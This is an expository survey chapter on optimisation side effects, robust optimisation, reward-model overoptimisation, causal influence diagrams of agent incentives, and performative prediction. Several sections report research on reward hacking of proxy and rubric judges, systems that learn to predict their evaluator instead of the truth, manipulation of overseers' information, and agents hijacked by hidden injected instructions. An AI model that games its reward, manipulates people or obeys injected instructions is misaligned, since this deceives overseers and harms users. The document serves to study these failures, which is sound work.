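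Plans can go to extremes even when trade-offs are not linear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in their model, which allows curved trade-offs between resources, any attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum if the optimisation converges. A forecaster can therefore look for anything the plan uses that the objective does not count, and expect the plan to use as much of it as possible.

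Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an approach similar to the cap. The designer sets a *slack*, the amount of the main objective that the AI system may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of £3, the routing software could move 60 parcels. The assigned task still takes priority, so the researchers advise against this approach when a side effect threatens safety.

### Testing a plan against errors

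*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see when the best plan changes. In the parcel example, the best plan changes when the social cost passes 5 pence. The company therefore only needs to know whether the cost is above or below 5 pence, which is much easier to work out than the exact cost.

Analysts often vary one input at a time, which can hide problems that appear only when several inputs change together. Suppose the 5 pence saving comes from both fuel and drivers' time, and each could save 3 pence less than expected. Either shortfall alone would still leave a saving of 2 pence, so the plan would not change, but both together would produce a loss of 1 penny. And if the model has no entry for harm to the school, the company won't discover that harm by varying the price of fuel.

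*Robust optimisation* requires the planner to state in advance which errors are possible. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) explains that the planner lists the values the uncertain inputs might take, called the *uncertainty set*, and judges each plan by its worst outcome within that set. The planner then chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best.

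Suppose there are two short cuts. Compared with the main road, each saves 5 pence a parcel when it is clear and costs an extra 3 pence when it is blocked. If the company believes that at most one will be blocked, it gets the best worst case by sending 50 of its 100 parcels down each. With one blocked, it saves £2.50 on the clear short cut and loses £1.50 on the other, a net saving of £1. Sending all 100 down one short cut could lose £3. When both are clear, either plan saves £5, so splitting the parcels does not reduce the saving.

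The guarantee holds only if the set includes what actually happens. If a marathon blocks both short cuts, the robust plan loses £3. If the company had allowed for that, its robust plan would have been to use neither, which gives up £5 on every clear day. Large sets can produce plans too cautious to be useful, though *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that robust solutions are often close to those of methods based on probabilities. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) observes that researchers often take the set as given rather than address how to construct it. It proposes working backwards, by fixing how much one is willing to give up for robustness and finding the most robust plan within that limit.

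A newer variant, *distributionally robust optimisation*, applies the same idea to probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes it as choosing the decision that performs best under the worst probability distribution in a stated family. The family might include, for instance, every distribution in which each short cut is blocked on between 5 and 20 percent of days. This method can reduce the optimiser's curse when a planner has estimated the probabilities from too little data. But it assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family, as *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) states explicitly. Neither version protects the school if it isn't in the model.

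### An untested proposal for finding omitted costs

*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, June 2025) proposes a procedure to account for outsiders in the objective. The procedure uses the economics of externalities to identify who is affected and how, and systems thinking to trace how the effects spread and feed back.

The procedure has six steps. The designers write down the original optimisation problem, list everyone it affects, and identify the practice that caused the harm, such as ignorance or a focus on short-term gains. They then quantify the harm, trace its wider connections, and decide at which level to address the harm. The four levels run from day-to-day operations, through rules and monitoring, to long-term strategy.

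One of the three examples from Nokhiz and colleagues is a company that gives employees time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting. The schedule also breaks up the informal conversations through which colleagues share ideas. To correct this, the company would estimate the costs and benefits of contact between each pair of employees and add them to the objective. A company with 100 employees has 4,950 pairs, and Nokhiz and colleagues don't explain how it would get reliable numbers for them. Their hiring example is easier to apply. Software that picks the highest-scoring candidates must also keep every group's hiring rate at 80 percent or more of the highest group's rate.

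Nokhiz and colleagues did not test their proposal. Their position paper gives formulas for the three examples but no experiment or data. Each example starts from a problem that earlier research had already described, so the examples show how to write a known harm into an objective but not whether the procedure would find an unknown one. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that identifying all the affected people and their goals remains difficult. A simple test would be to give several teams the same design, have half of them follow the six steps, and compare every team's predicted harms with what happens after launch.

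### Optimising against a reward model

The optimiser's curse also occurs in machine learning. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This is the same kind of choice as the one among 100 route plans.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from those labels. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose, levelled off and then fell, following the formula

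gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately log n − 1. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score rises from 0.90 for the best of 10 answers to 1.25 for the best of 1,000, then falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000.

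Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it held up when they ran the experiment up to 60,000. They had forecast the size of an effect, which is rare in this field, although the forecast covered only one setup with an artificial judge.

The optimiser's curse explains why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why it falls. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Heavy-tailed independent errors could bring it back down to its starting level but no lower, because a better answer would always have a better chance of winning. If the average gold score falls below its starting level, the errors must therefore be related to quality, as when padding raises an answer's score but makes the answer worse.

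### What later work has added

The same rise and fall has since appeared in several other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

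The best-looking option can also disappoint when an AI judge scores answers against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also graded the model, on questions from other sources. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but if it were always too harsh by the same amount, its scores would all be lower and would not decline over time for that reason.

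Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on the same tricks every time. At best, this reduced the science decline to 16.4 points. Random omission fits an explanation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to average out over many training steps, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, rewards the same trick every time.

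Developers who compare training methods only by proxy score can also pick the worse one. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a method that gave the proxy less weight when an independent check disagreed with it ended with a slightly lower proxy score than standard training (0.549 against 0.564), but a higher score from an independent judge (0.317 against 0.271).

How far to optimise depends partly on how much human feedback the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the maximum gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. More data raises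 the maximum gain very slowly, by only about 41 percent when M goes from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak scores. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the square-root form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They also used a gold model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model on the reward. The rule has not yet been tested with human preferences or full training.

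Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will do worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A suitably limited agent can still do better than the ignorant one, even with a poor objective. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, though they argue that grouping similar outcomes together would not change the conclusion much.

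The amount of information the theorem requires depends on how often a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where perfect is 1, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would score about 0.01. If no outcome is achievable in more than one in a million possible environments, the theorem requires at least 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. If the limit is one in a trillion, the minimum rises to about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to check this.

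## How can a causal diagram show what a system has reason to influence?

The multi-task model needs a weight for every quality, and correcting for the optimiser's curse requires knowing how large the errors are. Engineers often have neither before launch. They are more likely to know which parts of a system affect which others, for instance that a recommender's posts can change users' opinions and that opinions affect clicks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an analyst can work out from this knowledge alone.

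### From causes to decisions

A *structural causal model* describes a system as a set of variables. Some are *exogenous*, which means the model gives their probabilities but does not explain them. The others are *endogenous*, and the value of each is a function of its direct causes. All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables, so their values determine the values of all the others.

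Suppose a site shows one post to a user with moderate opinions. The exogenous variables are whether the user is susceptible to polarisation, which has a probability of 0.5, and a random number between 0 and 1. The model has two functions:

opinion = polarised if the post is polarising and the user is susceptible; otherwise moderate

click = yes if the random number is below the click rate; otherwise no

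The click rate depends on the post and on the user's opinion after seeing it.

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral post** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Polarising post** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the functions for all other variables unchanged. For example, an analyst can set opinion to moderate and find that users would click on the polarising post at a rate of 0.3 if it changed nobody's mind.

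A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are its goals. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. No rule determines the decision until the agent adopts a policy, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected score. In the example, the post is the decision and the click is the goal. One arrow runs directly from the post to the click, and a second path runs from the post through opinion to the click.

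### What a grade predictor would use

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses software to predict applicants' grades. The software is given each applicant's gender and high school, and is scored on its accuracy. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades.

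A variable has *value of information* if the agent could score higher by observing it before deciding. To test for this, the analyst draws an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. The analyst then checks whether the variable could still carry information about the score, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

The formal version of this check is *d-separation*. It traces each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether any node blocks it. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain of causes or a common cause of its neighbours on the path. A common effect of its neighbours blocks the path unless the agent knows it or one of its consequences. For example, burglaries and small earthquakes may be unrelated, but both can set off an alarm. If the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes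 a burglary less likely.

In the university's diagram, the high school passes the test, but gender and race do not. Race fails because the software is already given the applicant's high school, and this blocks the only path from race to grades. The quality of the applicant's education passes even though the software is not given it, and the software has reason to infer it from the school.

A *response incentive* on a variable exists when every optimal policy would sometimes decide differently if the variable were different. To test for one, the analyst deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that have no value of information, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. The arrow from gender disappears, but the path from race through the high school to the prediction remains. If students from one school average 70 and students from another average 60, an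 applicant whose race led them to the second school gets a prediction 10 points lower than they would have got otherwise. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when all optimal policies are *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that changing an applicant's race would sometimes change the decision.

The university can remove this incentive by withholding the high school from the software. But then nothing the software observes blocks the path from race to grades, so race gains value of information. If the university later adds an input that happens to reveal race, perhaps a postcode, the software will have reason to use it.

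A system's incentives depend on its objective as well as its data. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, compare two universities that both consider applicants' choice of department. One wants to admit the right number of students to each department and would gain nothing from knowing applicants' gender. The other covertly wants to change the balance between men and women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. Gender affects admission through the choice of department at both universities, but only the second may have reason to infer it.

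### What a recommender would influence

Everitt and colleagues (2019) asked which variables an agent would benefit from setting if it could set any of them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues pointed out that these include variables the agent cannot set. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. A recommender might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it can't change the opinions they arrived with.

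An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can raise its score by influencing that variable. A diagram *admits* such an incentive if it has a directed path from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the score. In the recommender's diagram, users' opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path, but their original opinions and the site's model of those original opinions don't.

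The exact definition uses a hypothetical case in which the agent keeps its decision, but the variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision. The agent has an incentive to influence the variable if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected score.

With the click rates above, the neutral post earns 0.4 clicks per user. The polarising post leaves half the users moderate and polarises the other half, so it earns 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 clicks per user. The optimal policy therefore shows the polarising post. If the site showed the polarising post but opinions stayed as the neutral post would have left them, it would earn only 0.3. The remaining 0.15 comes from changing people's opinions, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

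The path test does not detect side effects. Wet pedestrians had no effect on the self-driving car's score, so it had no incentive to soak them, but it drove through the puddles anyway. The test also does not distinguish good influence from bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which studies AI systems that a human can override, notes that honest reports and manipulation both work through the information the human receives. A diagram therefore admits a control incentive on that information in either case.

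### Scoring a post as if opinions had stayed the same

One remedy is for the site to score each post as if opinion had stayed moderate. The polarising post then scores 0.3, and the neutral post wins with 0.4. The site gives up 0.05 clicks per user.

Everitt and colleagues suggest doing this in practice by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. If that model were trained on ordinary click records, it would predict 0.45 for the polarising post, and the problem would return. They propose training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own. This removes the influence of earlier posts, but it would not be enough in the example above, where a single post changes a user's opinion and then gets the click.

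Diagrams can also suggest other changes. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answers prove correct. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true, so the system has reason to influence the world through its answers. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed avoiding this by tossing a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, which cuts the link from the world to the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded according to whether it was right, but nobody reads the answer, which cuts the link from the answer to the world.

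*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalised the idea of ignoring some of an action's effects. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that reach the score by approved routes. The designers first identify the *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are one example, since it may be inappropriate for a company to rank them. Another is the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately.

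The designers then score each action as if the delicate part had followed its natural course. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate that course. The simplest is to hold the delicate part at its current value, as in the example above. Another is to forecast how it usually changes. If a tenth of moderates would become polarised anyway, the polarising post scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33, which is still below the alternative. The best-justified method is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust, but this requires a good simulator.

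They illustrate the result with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the score treats the person as still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way, because the objective removes only the reason to push.

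### What a path-specific objective fails to protect

Suppose the site has a third post, which half of all users click, whatever their opinions. It also polarises half of the moderates who see it. This post gets 0.5 under both the original score and the path-specific one, so the recommender chooses it either way. The recommender has no reason to polarise anyone, but it does so as a side effect of showing a popular post.

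Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand influence from many directions, but say this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

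Their own experiment shows an unstable case. They simulated a site with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so to some extent even when the recommendations were random. More accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed each user the same topics more often.

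The method would also be difficult to use on a real site. Designers need to observe opinions at least partly. They must also decide which parts of the world are delicate, a decision Farquhar and colleagues call ethically complicated. When effects unfold over several steps, designers cannot work out from experiments alone what an action contributes by each route. They can do so with a simulator, which can replay the same events with one variable changed.

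### Possible incentives and actual ones

If a diagram has no path from the decision through a variable to the score, no choice of functions can create an instrumental control incentive on that variable. If there is such a path, at least one choice of functions creates that incentive, but the real system's functions may not.

Suppose the polarising post polarises only a quarter of moderates. It then earns 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.375, and the neutral post wins with 0.4. Since moderate and polarised users click on the neutral post equally often, changing their opinions would not affect the score, so the incentive disappears. The diagram is the same as before, so to predict which post will win, a forecaster also needs to know whether the polarising post polarises more than a third of moderates.

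In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can overstate incentives. They cite Christopher Meek's theorem that, in ordinary causal graphs, almost all probability distributions produce the dependence that the graph allows. They expect a similar result for incentives. In the last example, the incentive disappears only because the two click rates are exactly equal. If polarised users clicked on neutral posts at a rate of 0.39, the system would have an incentive to keep users moderate, but the effect of opinion on the score would be just 0.0025. Even if almost every path carries some incentive, the diagram does not show its strength or direction.

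This analysis depends on having the right graph. If the engineers forget the arrow from posts to opinions, the test will show no incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective, so engineers already know them. Arrows that describe people are less certain. For example, studies on X and Meta's platforms produced conflicting results about whether feeds affect political opinions. Learning the arrows from data is also difficult, but the analysis is simple enough to repeat for each plausible graph.

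### Why a trained system may behave differently

The definitions concern optimal policies, and training may not find one. Suppose a recommender tries each post on 100 users and keeps the one with more clicks. If the true click rates are 0.40 for the neutral post and 0.45 for the polarising one, it will pick the neutral post by luck nearly a quarter of the time. With 1,000 users per post, that falls to about 1 percent. Everitt and colleagues say that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that more intelligent systems approach. In this example, a better optimiser is more likely to choose the polarising post.

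A capable system may also have learned a different goal from the one in the diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. If the engineer is right about every training example, predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's opinion earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers later, on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

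Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce a system that predicts the evaluator, even if the feedback during training was perfect. They assume that the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training, and that the training method doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform optimally within it. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that can adapt optimally to new conditions will predict the evaluator. A causal diagram drawn with accuracy as the goal would then show the incentives of a different system from the one that was trained.

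Everitt and colleagues list several further limits in the 2019 paper. Diagrams are poorly suited to situations where one event changes which variables affect each other later. Incentives often depend on the agent's beliefs as much as on the facts, so a recommender that treats opinions as fixed would have no reason to change them. The method also assumes that agents choose actions for their effects, which not every theory of rational choice recommends. It covers only a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

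### Diagrams with several agents

Other people's decisions may depend on the policy an agent adopts. An ordinary influence diagram treats those decisions as part of the environment, whereas a *multi-agent influence diagram* gives each player its own decision and goal nodes. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) shows the difference with an adversary who responds strategically only in the multi-agent version. A diagram of a recommender would also need decision nodes for users who deliberately adapt to it.

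*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines these diagrams with causal models. The resulting *causal games* add nodes for the rules by which players decide and for the functions that govern everything else. Arrows between these nodes show which rules a player needs to know to choose its own. An analyst can then distinguish a change that players know about before choosing their rules from one that comes too late for them to adjust.

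One of their examples is a firm whose automated hiring system can see whether applicants went to university but not whether they work hard. A job is worth 5 to a worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker. It loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker and 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If half of all workers are hard-working, there is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, earning an average of 0.5 per applicant.

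Suppose tougher exams raise the cost of university for lazy workers from 2 to 6. If these workers hear about the change before deciding, they can stay away, since a job worth 5 no longer covers the cost. Graduates are then all hard workers, and the firm earns 1.5 per applicant. If the change comes after they have committed, they still go to university and the firm still earns 0.5. Both before and after the change, there is another equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. A forecaster therefore has to state whether a prediction holds in every equilibrium or only in some.

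Hammond and colleagues also model British home insurance, where insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal. The regulator proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In the diagram, the ban removes the arrows from a customer's current insurer to the two firms' prices. The firms know about the ban before they set their pricing rules, so in the model they can choose new ones.

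### Agents that draw their own diagrams

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues descriptive because it works out from a given graph what the agent has an incentive to do. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, instead used diagrams to change how agents behave. Before acting, their language-model agents drew a causal influence diagram of each task that included possible harms, such as a privacy violation. Software checked the diagram for structural errors such as loops, then converted it into text, which the agent consulted before each action. The agent could also revise the diagram as it learned more.

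They tested the method with four models from 2024 on three sets of tasks. One set had 4,050 cases in which an agent received harmful code or a request to write some. The table compares the diagrams with an existing prompt with instructions to put safety first and look for risks.

| Model | Refused with safety prompt | Refused with diagram | Harm done with safety prompt | Harm done with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
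| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

The diagrams helped every model, but the agents still did harm in at least a third of cases.

In another set, agents operated a simulated Android phone. With diagrams, GPT-4o refused 80 percent of 35 risky tasks, about three times as many as with a safety prompt. When it could not revise its diagram, it refused only 37 percent, because many risks appeared partway through a task. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turned out to be about planning a theft. On the harmful code, where the danger was visible from the start, revising the diagram made almost no difference.

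These gains had drawbacks. Each action cost about three times as much, although on the coding tasks a smaller model could draw the diagrams equally well and halve the expense. GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14 percent fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. On the third set of tasks, which included requests to help with fraud and drug dealing, refusals improved less and performance on harmless requests fell.

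The method also relies on the model to draw a sensible diagram. Ten of the phone tasks contained hidden instructions from an attacker, for example in a message or social media post. GPT-4o resisted seven with diagrams and one without, and Claude resisted ten with diagrams and seven without. Gemini resisted one with diagrams and none without, while Qwen resisted three either way. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the hidden instructions.

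The agents did not apply the path test or any of the other criteria, so the results are not evidence that those criteria predict behaviour. It is also unclear how much the arrows helped, since drawing a diagram makes an agent think longer about what could go wrong. Researchers could test this by giving some agents the same list of possible harms with the arrows removed or shuffled. If those agents refused just as often, the benefit would come from listing the harms rather than from the causal structure.

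## What happens when people adapt to the system?

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. When a navigation app recommends the fastest road, drivers crowd onto it and it stops being the fastest. A causal influence diagram can include such reactions as arrows, but it does not show where they lead once the bank or the app retrains its model on the results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of these reactions, and calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise", for example, is performative because it makes a promise.

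### A forecast that moves its target

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a *distribution map*, which links each model to the data that result from deploying it.

Suppose a bank has many identical loan applicants, and its whole model is a single number θ, the forecast chance that an applicant will default. The bank charges more interest when θ is higher, so the distribution map is

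chance of default = 0.3 + 0.5θ

The bank scores its forecast by squared error. The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and the loss is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. On any fixed set of records, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the default rate in those records.

Records from before the bank used forecasts show a default rate of 30 percent, so the bank starts with a forecast of 0.3. Interest rates rise and 45 percent of borrowers default. The bank retrains on the new records and forecasts 0.45, which raises the default rate to 52.5 percent. The forecasts continue through 0.525 and 0.5625 towards 0.6, where they settle because a forecast of 0.6 produces a default rate of 60 percent. This is *performative stability*, the state in which a deployed model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

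A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces. In this example, that loss is 0.3 − 0.1θ, so the optimal forecast is 1.

| Forecast | Default rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

A forecast of 1 is too high, since only 80 percent of borrowers then default. It still scores better than the stable forecast because an 80 percent default rate is easier to predict than a 60 percent one. Rewarding accuracy can therefore reward changing the outcome, and here the score improves as more people default.

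The bank's final forecast depends on how it searches. Retraining treats each batch of records as given, so it stops at 0.6. If the bank instead tried different forecasts in different cities and kept the one with the lowest measured loss, it would end up at 1.

Stability also does not guarantee a good outcome. The stable forecast leads to twice as many defaults as a forecast of 0. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

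One remedy is to include the outcome in the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss can encourage favourable outcomes as well as accuracy. If the bank adds a penalty of more than 0.2 for each default, the forecast with the lowest total loss changes from 1 to 0. But retraining would still lead to 0.6, because each round takes the defaults in the records as given, so the penalty is the same for every forecast. A forecast of 0 would also be false, since 30 percent of borrowers would still default. For cases like this, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting the risk of default separately for each interest rate. The bank could then see that the high rate was causing defaults.

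### When does retraining settle down?

In the loan example, each round of retraining halves the distance to 0.6, because a change in the forecast moves the default rate half as far. The general condition from Perdomo and colleagues involves three quantities. The *sensitivity*, ε, is the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The *smoothness*, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The *curvature*, γ, is the least sharply that the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

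ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so this factor equals ε, and the distance is guaranteed to shrink if ε is below 1. The bank's ε is 0.5, so each round at least halves the distance.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that if any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. One of their examples fits a navigation app that forecasts the chance of a jam on a short cut. If the forecast is above one half, drivers stay away and the road is clear. Otherwise, they all take the short cut and it jams. If the app forecasts 0, the road jams, so the app retrains and forecasts 1. The road then empties, and the app retrains and forecasts 0 again. The app is as wrong as possible every time, and no stable forecast exists.

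If responses are weak, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. For the bank, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, so the guarantee is of little use. If borrowers responded a tenth as strongly, the stable forecast would be 0.316 and the optimal one 0.306, and the bank could ignore the difference.

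### Applicants who change their answers

The borrowers so far have changed only whether they repay. Applicants can also change the features the bank sees, for instance by opening extra credit accounts to raise their scores. Researchers call this *strategic classification*. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes it as a *leader-follower game*, also known as a Stackelberg game. The bank, as leader, commits to a rule and announces it. The applicants, as followers, then choose their best responses, each weighing the value of a loan against the effort and expense of changing their features.

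Suppose the bank scores applicants from 0 to 10, and only those with a natural score of 5 or more repay their loans. A loan is worth 2 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 1 to fake. If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 5, applicants with natural scores from 3 upwards will get loans. If it anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 7, only applicants with natural scores from 5 upwards will find it worth reaching, so every decision is correct. However, reliable applicants with natural scores between 5 and 7 now have to fake up to 2 points to get loans they deserved anyway.

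The cut-off of 7 is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader's best rule given how the followers will respond to it. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is the same as performative optimality. A stable rule is more like a Nash equilibrium, because the bank chooses it while taking the applicants' current behaviour as given.

That difference can cause trouble when the bank retrains its model. With a cut-off of 7, everyone whose natural score is between 5 and 7 reports a 7. The new records therefore contain no scores in that range, and a cut-off of 6 fits them as well as 7 does. If the retrained model happens to use 6, unreliable applicants with natural scores between 4 and 5 start getting loans.

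Perdomo and colleagues simulated this kind of game using real credit records and invented responses from applicants. Applicants could alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy enough to change.

The best rule also depends on whether applicants are gaming the score or improving. Podimata contrasts students who switch schools to get a better class rank with students who study more. If extra points made the bank's applicants more reliable, a cut-off of 5 would lead people with scores between 3 and 5 to improve and repay their loans, while a cut-off of 7 would exclude them. A forecaster therefore needs to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it.

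Most of these models assume that applicants know the rule and respond perfectly, and that the bank knows how much money or effort faking takes. Podimata considers the first assumption far from reality, and researchers have not agreed on a standard model of what applicants know.

### Stability with fewer assumptions

The condition for retraining to settle excludes many real systems. Doctors and schools often step in when a predicted risk crosses a threshold, so outcomes can jump, as traffic on the short cut can. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes no assumption about how people respond, but allows the learner to choose at random among several models. It considers *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For any such algorithm, the paper proves that an even mixture of the models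 it has deployed becomes stable over time, meaning that no single model would have fitted the resulting data noticeably better.

One such algorithm for the navigation app retrains on all past days instead of only the latest. After a first forecast of 0, its forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching one half. The road jams every other day, so no fixed forecast would do much better in the long run. But the forecasts are useless to drivers, because the road is clear on exactly the days when the app gives the higher chance of a jam.

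Each new model also takes time to deploy. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs roughly d × log(1/t) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and t is how far from perfectly stable the result may be. With 10 parameters and a t of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general rate in their other paper implies about a million.

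This method also works for any response, but it requires a *convex* loss, one shaped like a bowl, with no dips above its lowest point. Most neural networks do not have one. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than this one when high accuracy is required, so a model with millions of parameters could need millions of deployments. If responses are weak and smooth, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

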